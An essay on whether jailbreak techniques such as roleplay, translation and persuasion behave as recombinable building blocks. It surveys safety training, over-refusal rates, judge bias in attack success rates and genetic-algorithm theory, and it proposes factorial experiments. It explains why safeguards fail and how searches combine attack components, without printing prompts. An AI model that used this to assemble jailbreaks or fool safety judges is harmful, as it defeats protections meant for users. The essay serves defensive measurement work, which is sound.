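# Do jailbreaks have recombinable building blocks, and what would that mean for defense?

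## The question: what it would mean for a jailbreak to have building blocks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after its release, and researchers have since collected and built many more. Most combine two or more techniques, commonly roleplay, translation, persuasion or disguised wording. Each separable technique is a component, and a jailbreak with two or more components is a composite.

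People who defend models would like to know whether the components of jailbreaks behave like parts that can be recombined. If they do, the new jailbreaks that keep appearing may be new combinations of a small set of old components, and a defender could address those components one by one. If they don't, a defender who has studied every component still knows little about the next combination. Computer scientists had a long dispute over a similar question about genetic algorithms, which are search programs that breed solutions by joining parts of earlier ones. The theory behind these programs held that good solutions consist of "building blocks", and it gives us a more precise way to ask the question about jailbreaks than the word "modular" does.

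### How models learn to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then give it safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful queries paired with refusals. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

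Training a model to refuse partly protects it from jailbreaks, but also makes it refuse more harmless requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three small open models, which had only been pretrained, to refuse in three ways: by imitating good answers, by imitating answers that begin with written reasoning about safety, and by learning from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Before this training, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 55.5% of a set of 2,000 jailbreak prompts. Afterwards it complied with 47.8% with imitation, 45.3% with reasoning and 21.8% with preference pairs. On 250 harmless requests that merely look harmful, its refusals rose from 6.0% to 59.6% with imitation, 42.8% with reasoning and 34.4% with preference pairs. The preference method used a smaller training set, so the comparison between methods isn't perfectly clean.

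Xue and colleagues trace such wrongful refusals to refusal triggers, cues in the training data that a model learns to associate with refusing. Some of those cues have nothing to do with harm. If refusal depends partly on cues, a prompt that keeps the request but removes the cues may get through. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead trained the model with a grader that scores each answer for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two scores, so a helpful but unsafe answer earns nothing. The wording of the request matters less under this scheme because the reward depends on the model's answer.

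*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why safety training leaves gaps. It proposes two failure modes. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very improbable continuation. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in encodings, languages or formats in which it was never trained to refuse.

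Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building jailbreaks from each principle and running them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Their attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests they evaluated, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing. As a control, they reversed the instructions in one of the competing-objectives prompts, and GPT-4 produced no restricted content for any request. This suggests that the original prompt worked because of the content of its instructions, not merely because it was odd. These success rates don't show how vulnerable current models are. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the explanation as a prominent hypothesis, but acknowledges that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood.

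The two failure modes also suggest how combinations might behave. One kind of component pushes a model towards answering, and the other moves the request to where safety training doesn't reach. Two components that work in different ways might add to each other's effect, while two that work in the same way might be redundant. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together. The failure modes alone don't establish any of this, so it has to be measured, and the measurements have their own problems.

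### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak gets the model to actually comply, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is usually a program, because human graders are slow and expensive.

The crudest judge counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Translation into rarely used languages scored 96.0% under phrase matching, the highest of the eight, but only 2.7%, the lowest, under a stricter judge that checked whether each answer was specific and convincing. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

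*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had already measured this bias against human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average. The paper's own judge, which gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages scores for specificity and persuasiveness, was off by 0.01. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusal tended to make the answers worse, and they also lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. So adding a component to a composite jailbreak can make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well, and a lenient judge measures only the first effect.

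Studies disagree about how accurate the better judges are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels on 400 answers. The best matched the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failures as successes. Yet *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, found that four judges performed close to chance. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labeled only answers that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes the easy refusals. That makes the test unusually hard, but these are also the answers that determine a success rate.

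A little algebra from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, shows what judge errors do. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Then on average

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If a judge correctly labels 90% of successful jailbreak attempts as successes but also labels 10% of failed attempts as successes, a true success rate of 5% will be measured as 14%. An error of constant size wouldn't change rankings, but these error rates can vary with the model and the jailbreak. A component that changes the style of the answers may therefore change the judge's mistakes without changing the true success rate, and the final table won't distinguish this from a real change in success.

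Easy requests also inflate jailbreak success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which models had "failed" between 31% and 52% of the time without any jailbreak. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy it was meant to break.

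Retries also raise success rates, because most studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. With a 1% chance per attempt, 90 independent attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the jailbreak is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 unmodified, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and 83% of the requests counted as successes. The best jailbreak in the original benchmark had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge. Retries can also change rankings. In tests by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, a rewriting attack led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the number and arrangement of tries changed. Showing that one component beats another, or that two beat one, therefore requires keeping the requests, the judge and the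 number of tries fixed.

### One round of a genetic algorithm

John Holland first described genetic algorithms in the 1960s. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) sets out a simple version that works on strings of 0s and 1s, each of which stands for a candidate solution. It needs a population of strings and a fitness function, which gives every string a score. Suppose each string has eight bits and its fitness is the number of 1s in it. A population of four might look like this.

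| String | Fitness | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|
| 11100010 | 4 | 40% |
| 00010111 | 4 | 40% |
| 00100000 | 1 | 10% |
| 00001000 | 1 | 10% |

The program first selects parents at random, with each string's chance proportional to its fitness, and it may select the same string more than once. Suppose it selects the top two. In crossover, the program picks a cutting point, here after the third bit, and swaps the bits that follow. The parents 111|00010 and 000|10111 produce 11110111, with fitness 7, and 00000010, with fitness 1. Mutation then flips an occasional bit at random. If it flips the second bit of the weaker child, that child becomes 01000010, with fitness 2.

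In this example, the program fills the other two places by drawing the first and last strings in the table and copying them without crossover, as happens in some fraction of cases. The new population has fitnesses of 7, 2, 4 and 1. The average fitness has risen from 2.5 to 3.5, and the highest from 4 to 7. The program then repeats the round, typically for dozens or hundreds of generations.

One parent gave the best child the pattern `111*****` and the other gave it `*****111`, where an asterisk means either bit. Strings that fit the first pattern have an average fitness of 5.5, against 4 for all eight-bit strings. The pattern is also short, so only two of the seven possible cutting points fall inside it, whereas all seven fall inside `1******1`. A building block is a short pattern of above-average fitness that can join with others to form something fitter. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest state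 the building-block hypothesis in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* It holds that a genetic algorithm works well when such patterns can recombine into larger patterns that are fitter still. This is a hypothesis about why the method works, and the same paper reports that a simpler search beat the genetic algorithm in a case designed to suit the genetic algorithm.

Applied to jailbreaks, the string is a prompt, each bit records whether a component is present, and fitness is the attack success rate. The analogy is loose because a prompt has no fixed positions at which to cut, and its components are made of language, so one can change the meaning of another. The fitness score also comes from a fallible judge, so a search can produce prompts that fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several automated attacks as they ran and found no clear rise in human-rated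 harmfulness.

### Five claims in one

"Jailbreaks are modular" bundles together at least five claims, and each could be true while others are false.

1. Components recur across jailbreaks: the same techniques turn up in prompts that different people wrote for different requests. A defender cares because a short list of recurring techniques is something to collect examples of and train against.
2. Components survive being combined, so that one still works when another is present. Ten components make 1,013 possible composites. If most of those fall apart, because one technique garbles or contradicts another, the defender has far fewer to worry about.
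3. Their effects add. The joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, on a stated scale (the scale matters, because a success rate can't pass 100%). If this holds, ten tests of single components predict the results of all 1,013 composites, and nobody has to run them.
4. Recombination finds better jailbreaks than other kinds of search do, given the same number of tries. This tells a defender which attacker to simulate, and whether published jailbreaks are raw material for stronger ones.
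5. Components transfer between models. If they do, a weakness found in one model is a warning about the next, and attackers can rehearse on open models before they turn to a closed one.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Recurrence, for instance, may only show that people copy each other's prompts, including parts that do nothing. Even the third and fourth claims need not both be true. In the example above, the effects of the bits add perfectly, so crossover is unnecessary. A program that flips each bit in turn and keeps the improvements reaches the best string in eight trials.

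## What the genetic-algorithm debate established

A search can maximize the number of 1s, as in the eight-bit example, without crossover. Holland meant his theory for harder problems, in which several bits raise the score only together, and it gave a reason to expect that crossover would find such groups and combine them. Computer scientists have been testing this since the 1990s, mostly on artificial problems with building blocks they put in by hand. They therefore knew what the search should find, which nobody knows for jailbreaks.

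### Schemas and the schema theorem

Holland called patterns such as `111*****` schemas. A schema's order is the number of fixed bits, and its defining length is the distance from the first fixed bit to the last. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (Burjorjee, 2008) gives the example `1*0**0`, which has order 3 and defining length 5, because its first and last fixed bits are at positions 1 and 6. An eight-bit string matches 256 schemas, since each position can either keep its bit or become an asterisk. Scoring one string therefore gives a little evidence about each of the 256 schemas it matches, an effect Holland named implicit parallelism.

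Holland's schema theorem, from 1975, puts a lower limit on how fast a schema spreads. For an algorithm that selects parents in proportion to their fitness and cuts them at one point, the limit is

p′(H) ≥ p(H) × [f(H) / f̄] × [1 − c × d(H) / (L − 1)].

Here p(H) is the share of the population that matches schema H, and p′(H) is the expected share one generation later. The first bracket is the boost from selection, where f(H) is the average fitness of the strings that match H and f̄ is the average for the whole population. The second bracket is the chance that crossover doesn't cut through the schema, where c is the fraction of parents that undergo crossover, d(H) is the defining length, and L is the string's length, which gives L − 1 cutting points. The formula gives only a lower limit because the other parent may supply the bits that a cut removes, and crossover sometimes creates the schema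 from parents that lack it. This version omits mutation, which would add a further loss.

The four strings in the earlier example had an average fitness of 2.5. One of them, with fitness 4, matches `111*****`, which has a defining length of 2. If all parents undergo crossover, this schema's expected share of the next generation is at least 0.25 × 1.6 × 5/7, or about 29%, up from 25%. The schema `1*****1*` matches the same string and has the same fitness, but its defining length is 6, so its minimum expected share is only about 6%. Short schemas that stay well above average spread exponentially while they are rare, but long ones are not guaranteed to.

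### The gap between the theorem and the hypothesis

The schema theorem covers only patterns that are already in the population, though many people took it as the explanation of why genetic algorithms work. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) pointed out in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that the theorem doesn't address how new schemas arise and includes crossover only as a source of damage. The building-block hypothesis adds the claim that crossover joins short, fit schemas into longer, fitter ones.

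Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, showed that the schema theorem implies little about whether recombination produces fitter strings. Suppose a population contains the one string with high fitness, and all other possible strings have the same low fitness. Every schema that matches the good string then has above-average fitness, and the short ones spread as the theorem requires. But when the good string crosses with another, the children nearly always have low fitness, so the new members of these schemas are no fitter than strings drawn at random.

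Altenberg made the argument general with a theorem that George Price published in 1970 for population genetics. Take any property that can be measured on a string. Let φ be its expected value among the offspring of a pair of parents, and let w be the pair's relative fitness, which is the product of the two parents' fitnesses after dividing each by the population average. The average of the property in the next generation is then

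F̄′ = φ̄ + Cov(φ, w),

where φ̄ is the average offspring value if parents mate without regard to fitness. The covariance is positive when fitter parents tend to have offspring with more of the property.

Price's theorem leads to the schema theorem when the property is "matches schema H". If the property is instead "has a fitness above some high threshold", Price's theorem gives the rate at which the search produces very good strings, which is what a user cares about. The two uses involve different covariances, and neither determines the other, so schemas can spread as the schema theorem predicts without any increase in the number of better strings.

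Altenberg also derived what he called the "missing" schema theorem, which does concern the quality of the search. Its main term is another covariance. Crossover cuts each parent in two, and the search does well when fit pieces from the two parents tend to combine into fit offspring. This depends on the problem and on where the algorithm cuts. Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, derived an equation in which fit schemas do form from smaller fit ones, but they found no general preference for short schemas.

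Burjorjee spelled out what the hypothesis assumes about problems. Many short schemas must have above-average fitness. Combinations fitter than all their parts must be common, combinations less fit than all their parts must be rare, and the same must hold at each level as the combinations grow. Burjorjee considered this far too much to assume about problems that people encode in whatever way seems convenient. David Goldberg, a leading defender of the hypothesis, had compared critics of its weak theory to people who call airplanes unsafe because nobody has a formal proof of flight. That is a fair reply to someone who denies that genetic algorithms work, but it does little to explain why they work. The assumptions Burjorjee listed would be just as strong if made about jailbreaks.

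### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland built a problem in which the assumptions were true. Their first "Royal Road" function used strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A string earned credit for each block of all 1s, and more for completing adjacent pairs of blocks, then fours, then all eight. The 1992 experiments initially seemed to support the hypothesis. The genetic algorithm needed 590 generations on average to find the best string with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber, a program that improves a single string by small changes, never found it in the equivalent of 2,000 generations.

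The function R1 is simpler, because it drops the extra credit for combinations:

R1(x) = 8δ₁(x) + 8δ₂(x) + … + 8δ₈(x),

where δᵢ(x) is 1 if block i is all 1s and 0 otherwise. A string with exactly two complete blocks scores 16, and the best string scores 64. Within a block the reward is all or nothing, so seven 1s out of eight earn no more than none. Across blocks the effects add perfectly.

Mitchell and colleagues ran each program 200 times on R1 and counted how many strings it had to score to find the best one. The genetic algorithm scored 61,334 on average. Two hill climbers that accept only improvements never found the best string within 256,000. A third, random-mutation hill climbing, took 6,179, about a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm. It flips one random bit, keeps the change unless the fitness falls, and repeats. It outperforms the other hill climbers because it accepts ties.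 Most flips leave the R1 score unchanged, so a program that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck. A program that also accepts ties keeps changing the string at random until it completes a block, then rejects any flip that would break that block.

Crossover therefore looked successful in 1992 partly because it was compared with a weak alternative. A claim that recombination finds better jailbreaks is open to the same doubt until someone has compared recombination with a good simple search.

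#### Hitchhiking

The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of an effect called hitchhiking. When a string completes a block, selection copies the whole string, so any 0s elsewhere in it spread along with the block. Soon most of the population has 0s in the same places, and crossing two strings that both have a 0 in one position can't produce the 1 needed there. The effect is worst close to the completed block, since crossover seldom separates neighboring bits.

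The 1992 paper had already described how this happens. In the version with extra credit, a string with one completed pair of blocks scored 32, while a string with a single block scored 8. Copies of the higher-scoring string nearly took over the population within a few generations, and blocks that other strings had already found sometimes disappeared. The researchers had expected the extra credit for pairs and fours to provide stepping stones, but the average search time fell from 590 generations to 427 when they removed it.

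Components that do nothing could become common in jailbreaks in the same way, by sharing a prompt with one that works.

#### When crossover should win

Mitchell and colleagues calculated how long the hill climber should take. Let K be the number of bits in a block and N the number of blocks. With a single block, the expected time E(K, 1) is slightly more than 2^K evaluations, or 301.2 when K is 8. With N blocks, the first one to be complete takes about as long as that, because every flip falls in a block that still needs work. Later blocks take longer, because the program wastes flips on blocks it has already finished. When half the blocks are finished, half the flips are wasted and the wait for the next block doubles. Adding up the waits gives

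E(K, N) ≈ E(K, 1) × N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N),

which is approximately 2^K × N × (ln N + γ), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For R1 the first expression comes to 6,549 evaluations, close to the 6,179 in the experiment.

They then imagined an idealized genetic algorithm. It draws a completely new random string at every step. Whenever that string contains a block that the algorithm hasn't found before, it instantly crosses the new string with a saved one, so that the saved string holds every block found so far. A random string contains any given block with probability p = 1/2^K, so the probability that all N blocks have turned up by step t is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^N. The expected time works out at about

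2^K × (ln N + γ).

This time is shorter than the hill climber's by a factor of N, or roughly 700 evaluations for R1. The algorithm is faster because every new string tests all eight blocks, while each of the hill climber's single flips tests only one. Nobody could use this algorithm in practice, because someone would have to specify in advance which patterns are worth saving.

A real genetic algorithm can approach the ideal under certain conditions. The population must stay varied enough that no position holds the same bit in nearly every string, which requires a large population, slow selection and enough mutation. Selection must still be strong enough to preserve blocks once they appear. Crossover must join two blocks in much less time than it takes to discover one, and there must be enough blocks for a factor of N to matter. These conditions partly conflict, since heavy mutation keeps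 the population varied but also breaks up finished blocks.

When Mitchell and colleagues designed a function with these conditions in mind, the genetic algorithm did better. The new function had 128 bits and sixteen blocks, and fitness rose only slightly at each new level. Over 37 runs, the genetic algorithm reached the level of four complete neighboring blocks about twice as often as the hill climber, and much faster. Neither program reached the next level within a million evaluations. The researchers called these results preliminary. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest concluded that "it is not enough to invoke the Building-Block Hypothesis" to explain which problems suit a genetic algorithm.

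### The headless chicken test

Even where crossover helps, the exchange of good parts may not be the reason. Crossover can change half of a string in one step, while mutation usually flips a bit or two, and larger jumps alone sometimes help a search. *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* (Jones, 1995) proposed a test to separate these explanations. It compares the normal algorithm with a version that crosses each parent with a newly generated random string instead of another member of the population. The altered version still makes large jumps but no longer passes information between good solutions. If it does just as well, crossover was only acting as a large mutation, or macromutation, and a simpler program with no population may do as well or better. Jones's dissertation, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), calls this the "headless chicken"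 test.

The eight-bit example shows what the test compares. Crossing 111|00010 with 000|10111 gave a child with fitness 7. If a random string replaces the second parent, the child still gets 111, but its last five bits are random and contain 2.5 ones on average, so its expected fitness is 5.5. This child matches or beats the original one only about 19% of the time. In this one step, the second parent contributes something a random string usually wouldn't. Over a whole run, hitchhiking can remove that advantage by making the parents nearly identical.

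An algorithm can fail the test even on a problem that has building blocks. *A Simple Two-Module Problem to Exemplify Building-Block Assembly Under Crossover* (Watson, 2004) explains that this can happen because a program may be able to collect the blocks one after another. In R1, finishing one block doesn't make the next harder to recognize and only wastes some of the flips. Jones had found the same thing by running hill climbers with large mutations on problems made of separate blocks. For jailbreaks, the equivalent control would be to join part of a successful prompt to arbitrary text and see whether that works as well as joining two successful prompts.

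### Problems where crossover is essential

If crossover is unnecessary when blocks can be collected in sequence, it might be necessary when they can't. Watson built a simple problem to show this. A string has two halves of n bits each, with i ones in the left half and j in the right, and its fitness is

R(i, j) × (2^i + 2^j).

The factor R(i, j) is a random number between 0.5 and 1 that stays fixed for each pair i and j throughout a run. From a random start, completing one half is easy, because each additional 1 in the half with more 1s nearly doubles the fitness, which usually outweighs the random factor. Completing the other half is then very hard. If n is 20 and the left half is complete, 2^i is about a million. Going from five to six 1s in the right half adds only 32 to the sum, while a change in the random factor can shift the total by hundreds of thousands, so a hill climber gets stuck.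 Crossover can combine a finished left half from one string with a finished right half from another.

Watson ran a genetic algorithm with 400 strings in 20 groups, which exchanged a few members each generation. With crossover, the time to find the best string stayed low even for large n. Without crossover, it rose roughly exponentially, and for n = 60 no mutation rate Watson tried found the best string within 2,000 generations. If there were too few groups, they sometimes all completed the same half, and if they exchanged members too quickly, the whole population settled on one half before any useful crossover took place.

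Apart from the random factor, the contributions of the two halves add. Crossover is useful because progress on one half hides progress on the other. Watson noted that this feature was not part of the original intuition behind the building-block hypothesis.

Others have proved that such gaps exist, rather than relying on simulations. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) describes the first proof, by Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener. In one version of their problem, the fitness function leads the search to strings in which two thirds of the bits form an unbroken block of 1s. The best string is all 1s, but adding just a few more brings no reward. With 30 bits, mutation would have to flip the ten remaining 0s at once. Crossover can combine a string that has its block of twenty at the left end with one that has it at the right end, and 11 of the 29 cutting points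 produce the best string. As strings get longer, the expected time with crossover grows only polynomially, while algorithms of the same general type that rely on standard mutation almost always need exponential time.

Richard Watson and Jansen later proved an exponential gap for a function made explicitly of building blocks. In *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, Sudholt (2014) accepts the proof but objects that the blocks have a complicated, artificial internal structure and that the genetic algorithm was tailored to keep its population diverse. The result therefore shows that crossover can be essential but gives little idea of how often it is. This line of work continues in *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024), which constructs new royal road functions for problems with several goals at once.

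#### A factor of two on the simplest problem

Sudholt found a more natural result for OneMax, the counting problem from the eight-bit example, where every bit is its own building block. The proof covers a broad class of genetic algorithms that keep the best strings from one generation to the next. With moderate population sizes, those that use crossover are at least twice as fast as any algorithm that uses only standard mutation, ignoring terms that matter less as the string grows. For strings of n bits, the leading term in the expected number of evaluations falls from e × n × ln n to half that.

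Crossover helps because it lets the algorithm benefit from mutations that do both good and harm. Suppose 11100000 mutates into 11010000. The string has gained one 1 and lost another, so its fitness hasn't changed, and an algorithm without crossover has made no progress. But if the population keeps both strings, crossover can take the third bit from one and the fourth from the other to make 11110000. In Sudholt's experiments, crossover had the same advantage on royal road functions and several other functions with clear building blocks.

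This gain is real but modest. For 64 bits, the leading terms come to about 720 evaluations without crossover and 360 with it, while a program that flips each bit in turn needs only 64. The selection method also makes a great difference. Sudholt cites work by Pietro Oliveto and Carsten Witt on the classic genetic algorithm, which replaces its whole population every generation and selects in proportion to fitness. Even with crossover, this algorithm needs exponential time on OneMax, a perfectly additive problem, unless the population is large relative to the length of the string. This is because selection in proportion to fitness becomes almost random as the strings become similarly fit.

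### Deception, linkage and parts with no effect of their own

In a deceptive function, unlike in the examples so far, the short schemas with the highest average fitness lead away from the best string. Suppose the fitness of a four-bit string is 3 minus the number of 1s, except that 1111 scores 4. Strings that begin with 0 have an average fitness of 1.5, against 1.125 for strings that begin with 1, and the same is true of every other position. A search that follows these averages moves toward 0000, which scores only 3. A defender who tested four jailbreak components one at a time could similarly dismiss components that each make an attack less effective on their own and work only as a set.

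A search can still solve a problem made of many such groups if it keeps each group together. This depends on linkage, the tendency of certain bits to pass to a child as a unit. With one-point crossover, neighboring bits have strong linkage. To test how much this matters, Watson scattered the bits of each half at random along the string. In another test, he used uniform crossover, which takes each bit independently from either parent. Either change made the genetic algorithm about as slow as it was without crossover.

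After the Royal Road results, some researchers designed algorithms that try to detect which bits interact and recombine those groups whole, instead of relying on related bits being neighbors. Goldberg and others promoted these "competent" genetic algorithms. Burjorjee objected that they still rely on the assumption that a problem is made of building blocks, so their success wouldn't show that the building-block hypothesis explains ordinary genetic algorithms. Anyone who divides jailbreaks into components by hand is also deciding which parts belong together, and may split a group that only works as a whole.

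Burjorjee thought that ordinary genetic algorithms have a different strength. *Two Remarkable Computational Competencies of The Simple Genetic Algorithm* (Burjorjee, 2008) studies a function in which only three bits matter and their positions are unknown. In its basic form, the average fitness is 0.18 if the three bits are all 1s or all 0s, and −0.06 otherwise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes any single measurement nearly useless. No bit has an effect on its own. For example, if the first of the three bits is 1, the other two have four possible arrangements, of which one scores 0.18 and three score −0.06, for an average of zero.

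A genetic algorithm with uniform crossover found the three bits anyway. Burjorjee ran it 3,000 times and tracked one bit that mattered and one that didn't. After 200 generations, the bit that mattered had settled almost entirely on one value in every run, while the other had not done so in any run. On average, about 96% of the population shared the same successful triple. Uniform crossover constantly breaks such triples apart, which should prevent them from spreading if the building-block hypothesis is right. Burjorjee speculates that selection still makes the bits from successful triples more common, so they are more likely to come together again by chance, which in turn makes them more common still.

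Burjorjee also describes a harder function that depends on whether four bits contain an odd or an even number of 1s. No three of those bits have any effect on average, yet he reports that the genetic algorithm again identifies all four. He concludes from a symmetry argument that the number of evaluations needn't grow with the length of the string. But he can show only that each bit has a less than 0.5% chance of being misclassified, which would still allow several mistakes in a string of a thousand bits. Both functions are also artificial, with just a few bits that matter.

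Watson's *Analysis of recombinative algorithms on a non-separable building-block problem* (2001) gives another case without additive effects. In that problem, a block can be solved with all 1s or all 0s, and which is better depends on how the neighboring block was solved. Mutation-based search faces an exponentially growing number of dead ends, while crossover always has a path of steady improvement to the best string.

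### Additive effects and successful recombination

Recombination isn't necessarily the best way to search a problem with additive structure. The blocks of R1 add perfectly, yet a program that changes one bit at a time beat the genetic algorithm by a factor of ten. A recombining search can also succeed when effects don't add, as Burjorjee's algorithm did with bits that have no separate effects. So even if an automated attack builds strong jailbreaks by joining parts of older ones, a defender can't predict how strong the next combination will be from tests of its parts. That requires measuring the parts both separately and together.

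## How to tell whether effects add

To find out whether the effects of two components add, a researcher has to test the same requests under four conditions: neither component, the first alone, the second alone, and both together. This is the smallest factorial experiment, a design that tests every combination of the factors. Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates worked out the theory for agricultural trials in the 1920s and 1930s.

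### Main effects and interactions

Let p₀ be the success rate of the plain request, p_A and p_B the rates with one component, and p_AB the rate with both. Component A changes the success rate by p_A − p₀ when B is absent and by p_AB − p_B when B is present. The main effect of A is the average of these two changes, and the interaction is the difference between them:

main effect of A = ½ × [(p_AB − p_B) + (p_A − p₀)]

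interaction = (p_AB − p_B) − (p_A − p₀) = p_AB − p_A − p_B + p₀.

The effects add if the interaction is zero. If it is positive, the two components do more together than their separate effects predict. Swapping A and B doesn't change the interaction. Yates also multiplied the interaction by ½, so published values for the same data can differ by a factor of two.

A main effect can mislead when the interaction is large. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial that sent smokers two sets of text messages, one about their capability to quit and the other about their opportunity. A month later, 41% of the smokers who received neither set reported that they had stopped, against 43% with either set alone and 31% with both. The interaction is 31 − 43 − 43 + 41 = −14 percentage points. The reported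 quit rate was 2 points higher with one set than with neither, but 12 points lower with both than with one. The main effect of each set is the average of these two differences, −5 points, which matches neither of them.

Each added component doubles the number of conditions, so K components produce 2^K conditions and 2^K − 1 effects (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2018, *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*). Ten components produce 1,024 conditions, 10 main effects, 45 two-way interactions and 968 interactions of three or more components. A three-way interaction is the amount by which the interaction between components A and B changes when C is added.

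Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. The formula combines four measured rates, each with its own error, and its standard error is twice that of a main effect. With 100 requests per condition and success rates near 50%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so an apparent interaction of 15 points could easily be noise. Using the same requests in all four conditions usually helps somewhat. The statistician Jerzy Neyman complained in 1935 that interactions were "practically undetectable" in experiments of ordinary size. Yates replied that only a factorial experiment can detect them at all. Walwyn and colleagues describe two schools of thought about such trials in medicine. One, which they trace to 1978, supports factorial trials only when researchers assume there are no interactions. The other, which goes back to Fisher and Yates, recommends them either way.

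Researchers can test a well-chosen fraction of the combinations instead of all of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studies four components of an AI coding system using eight of the 16 possible combinations. These eight keep the main effects separate from the two-way interactions, but each two-way interaction is mixed with another, so researchers can learn that some pair of components interacts without knowing which pair.

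### Why removing one component at a time isn't enough

Many researchers use a method that takes less work, called ablation. They start with the finished system, take out one component at a time and record how much performance falls. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this for checking that each component contributes, but warns that it doesn't show that the components are independent.

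Suppose a jailbreak with three components succeeds on 60% of requests. Removing any one component lowers this to 40%, and the plain request never succeeds. At least three situations fit these results.

| Components present | Effects add | Each needs a partner | Mostly redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Any one | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Any two | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All three | 60% | 60% | 60% |

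The ablation covers only the last two rows, which are the same in every column, so a defender can't use it to predict what happens when a filter removes two of the three components. The jailbreak could then succeed on 20%, 0% or 40% of requests. Ablation can mislead even more when either of two components is enough. Removing only one then doesn't lower the success rate, so both look useless, although removing both would stop the jailbreak.

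Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about interaction from this kind of evidence anyway. *NoeVera* (2026) describes a system that combines document search with simulated experiments. Removing any single component lowered its score by at most 0.03, while replacing the whole arrangement lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. The paper concludes that the gains come from components acting together. But five losses of 0.02 or 0.03 add up to about the same total, so components that don't interact could have produced the same results.

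The loss measured after removing a part can also overstate how much that part contributed, because removing it changes what the remaining parts receive. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) discusses this problem for layered defenses against malicious instructions. In a prompt, deleting a component also shortens the text and may leave later sentences referring to something that is no longer there. Replacing the component with neutral text of similar length is a fairer comparison.

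### Effects add only on a particular scale

Even a full factorial experiment can give a misleading answer, because success rates can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. An equally strong effect therefore changes the rate less near either limit. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a success rate p, have no such limits. Rates of 1.8%, 50% and 98.2% have log-odds of −4, 0 and 4, respectively.

Suppose each of two components adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of compliance, whether or not the other is present. Their effect in percentage points then depends on how often the model complies with the plain request.

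| Log-odds of plain request | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% | +28 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28 |

Against the model in the top row, the components look strongly synergistic because each gains 10 points alone and the two gain 48 together. Against the model in the bottom row, they look redundant because the second gains only 10 points after the first has gained 38. But the components do the same thing in every row, so a researcher who tested them on a well-defended and a weakly defended model could report opposite interactions where there is no real difference in how they combine.

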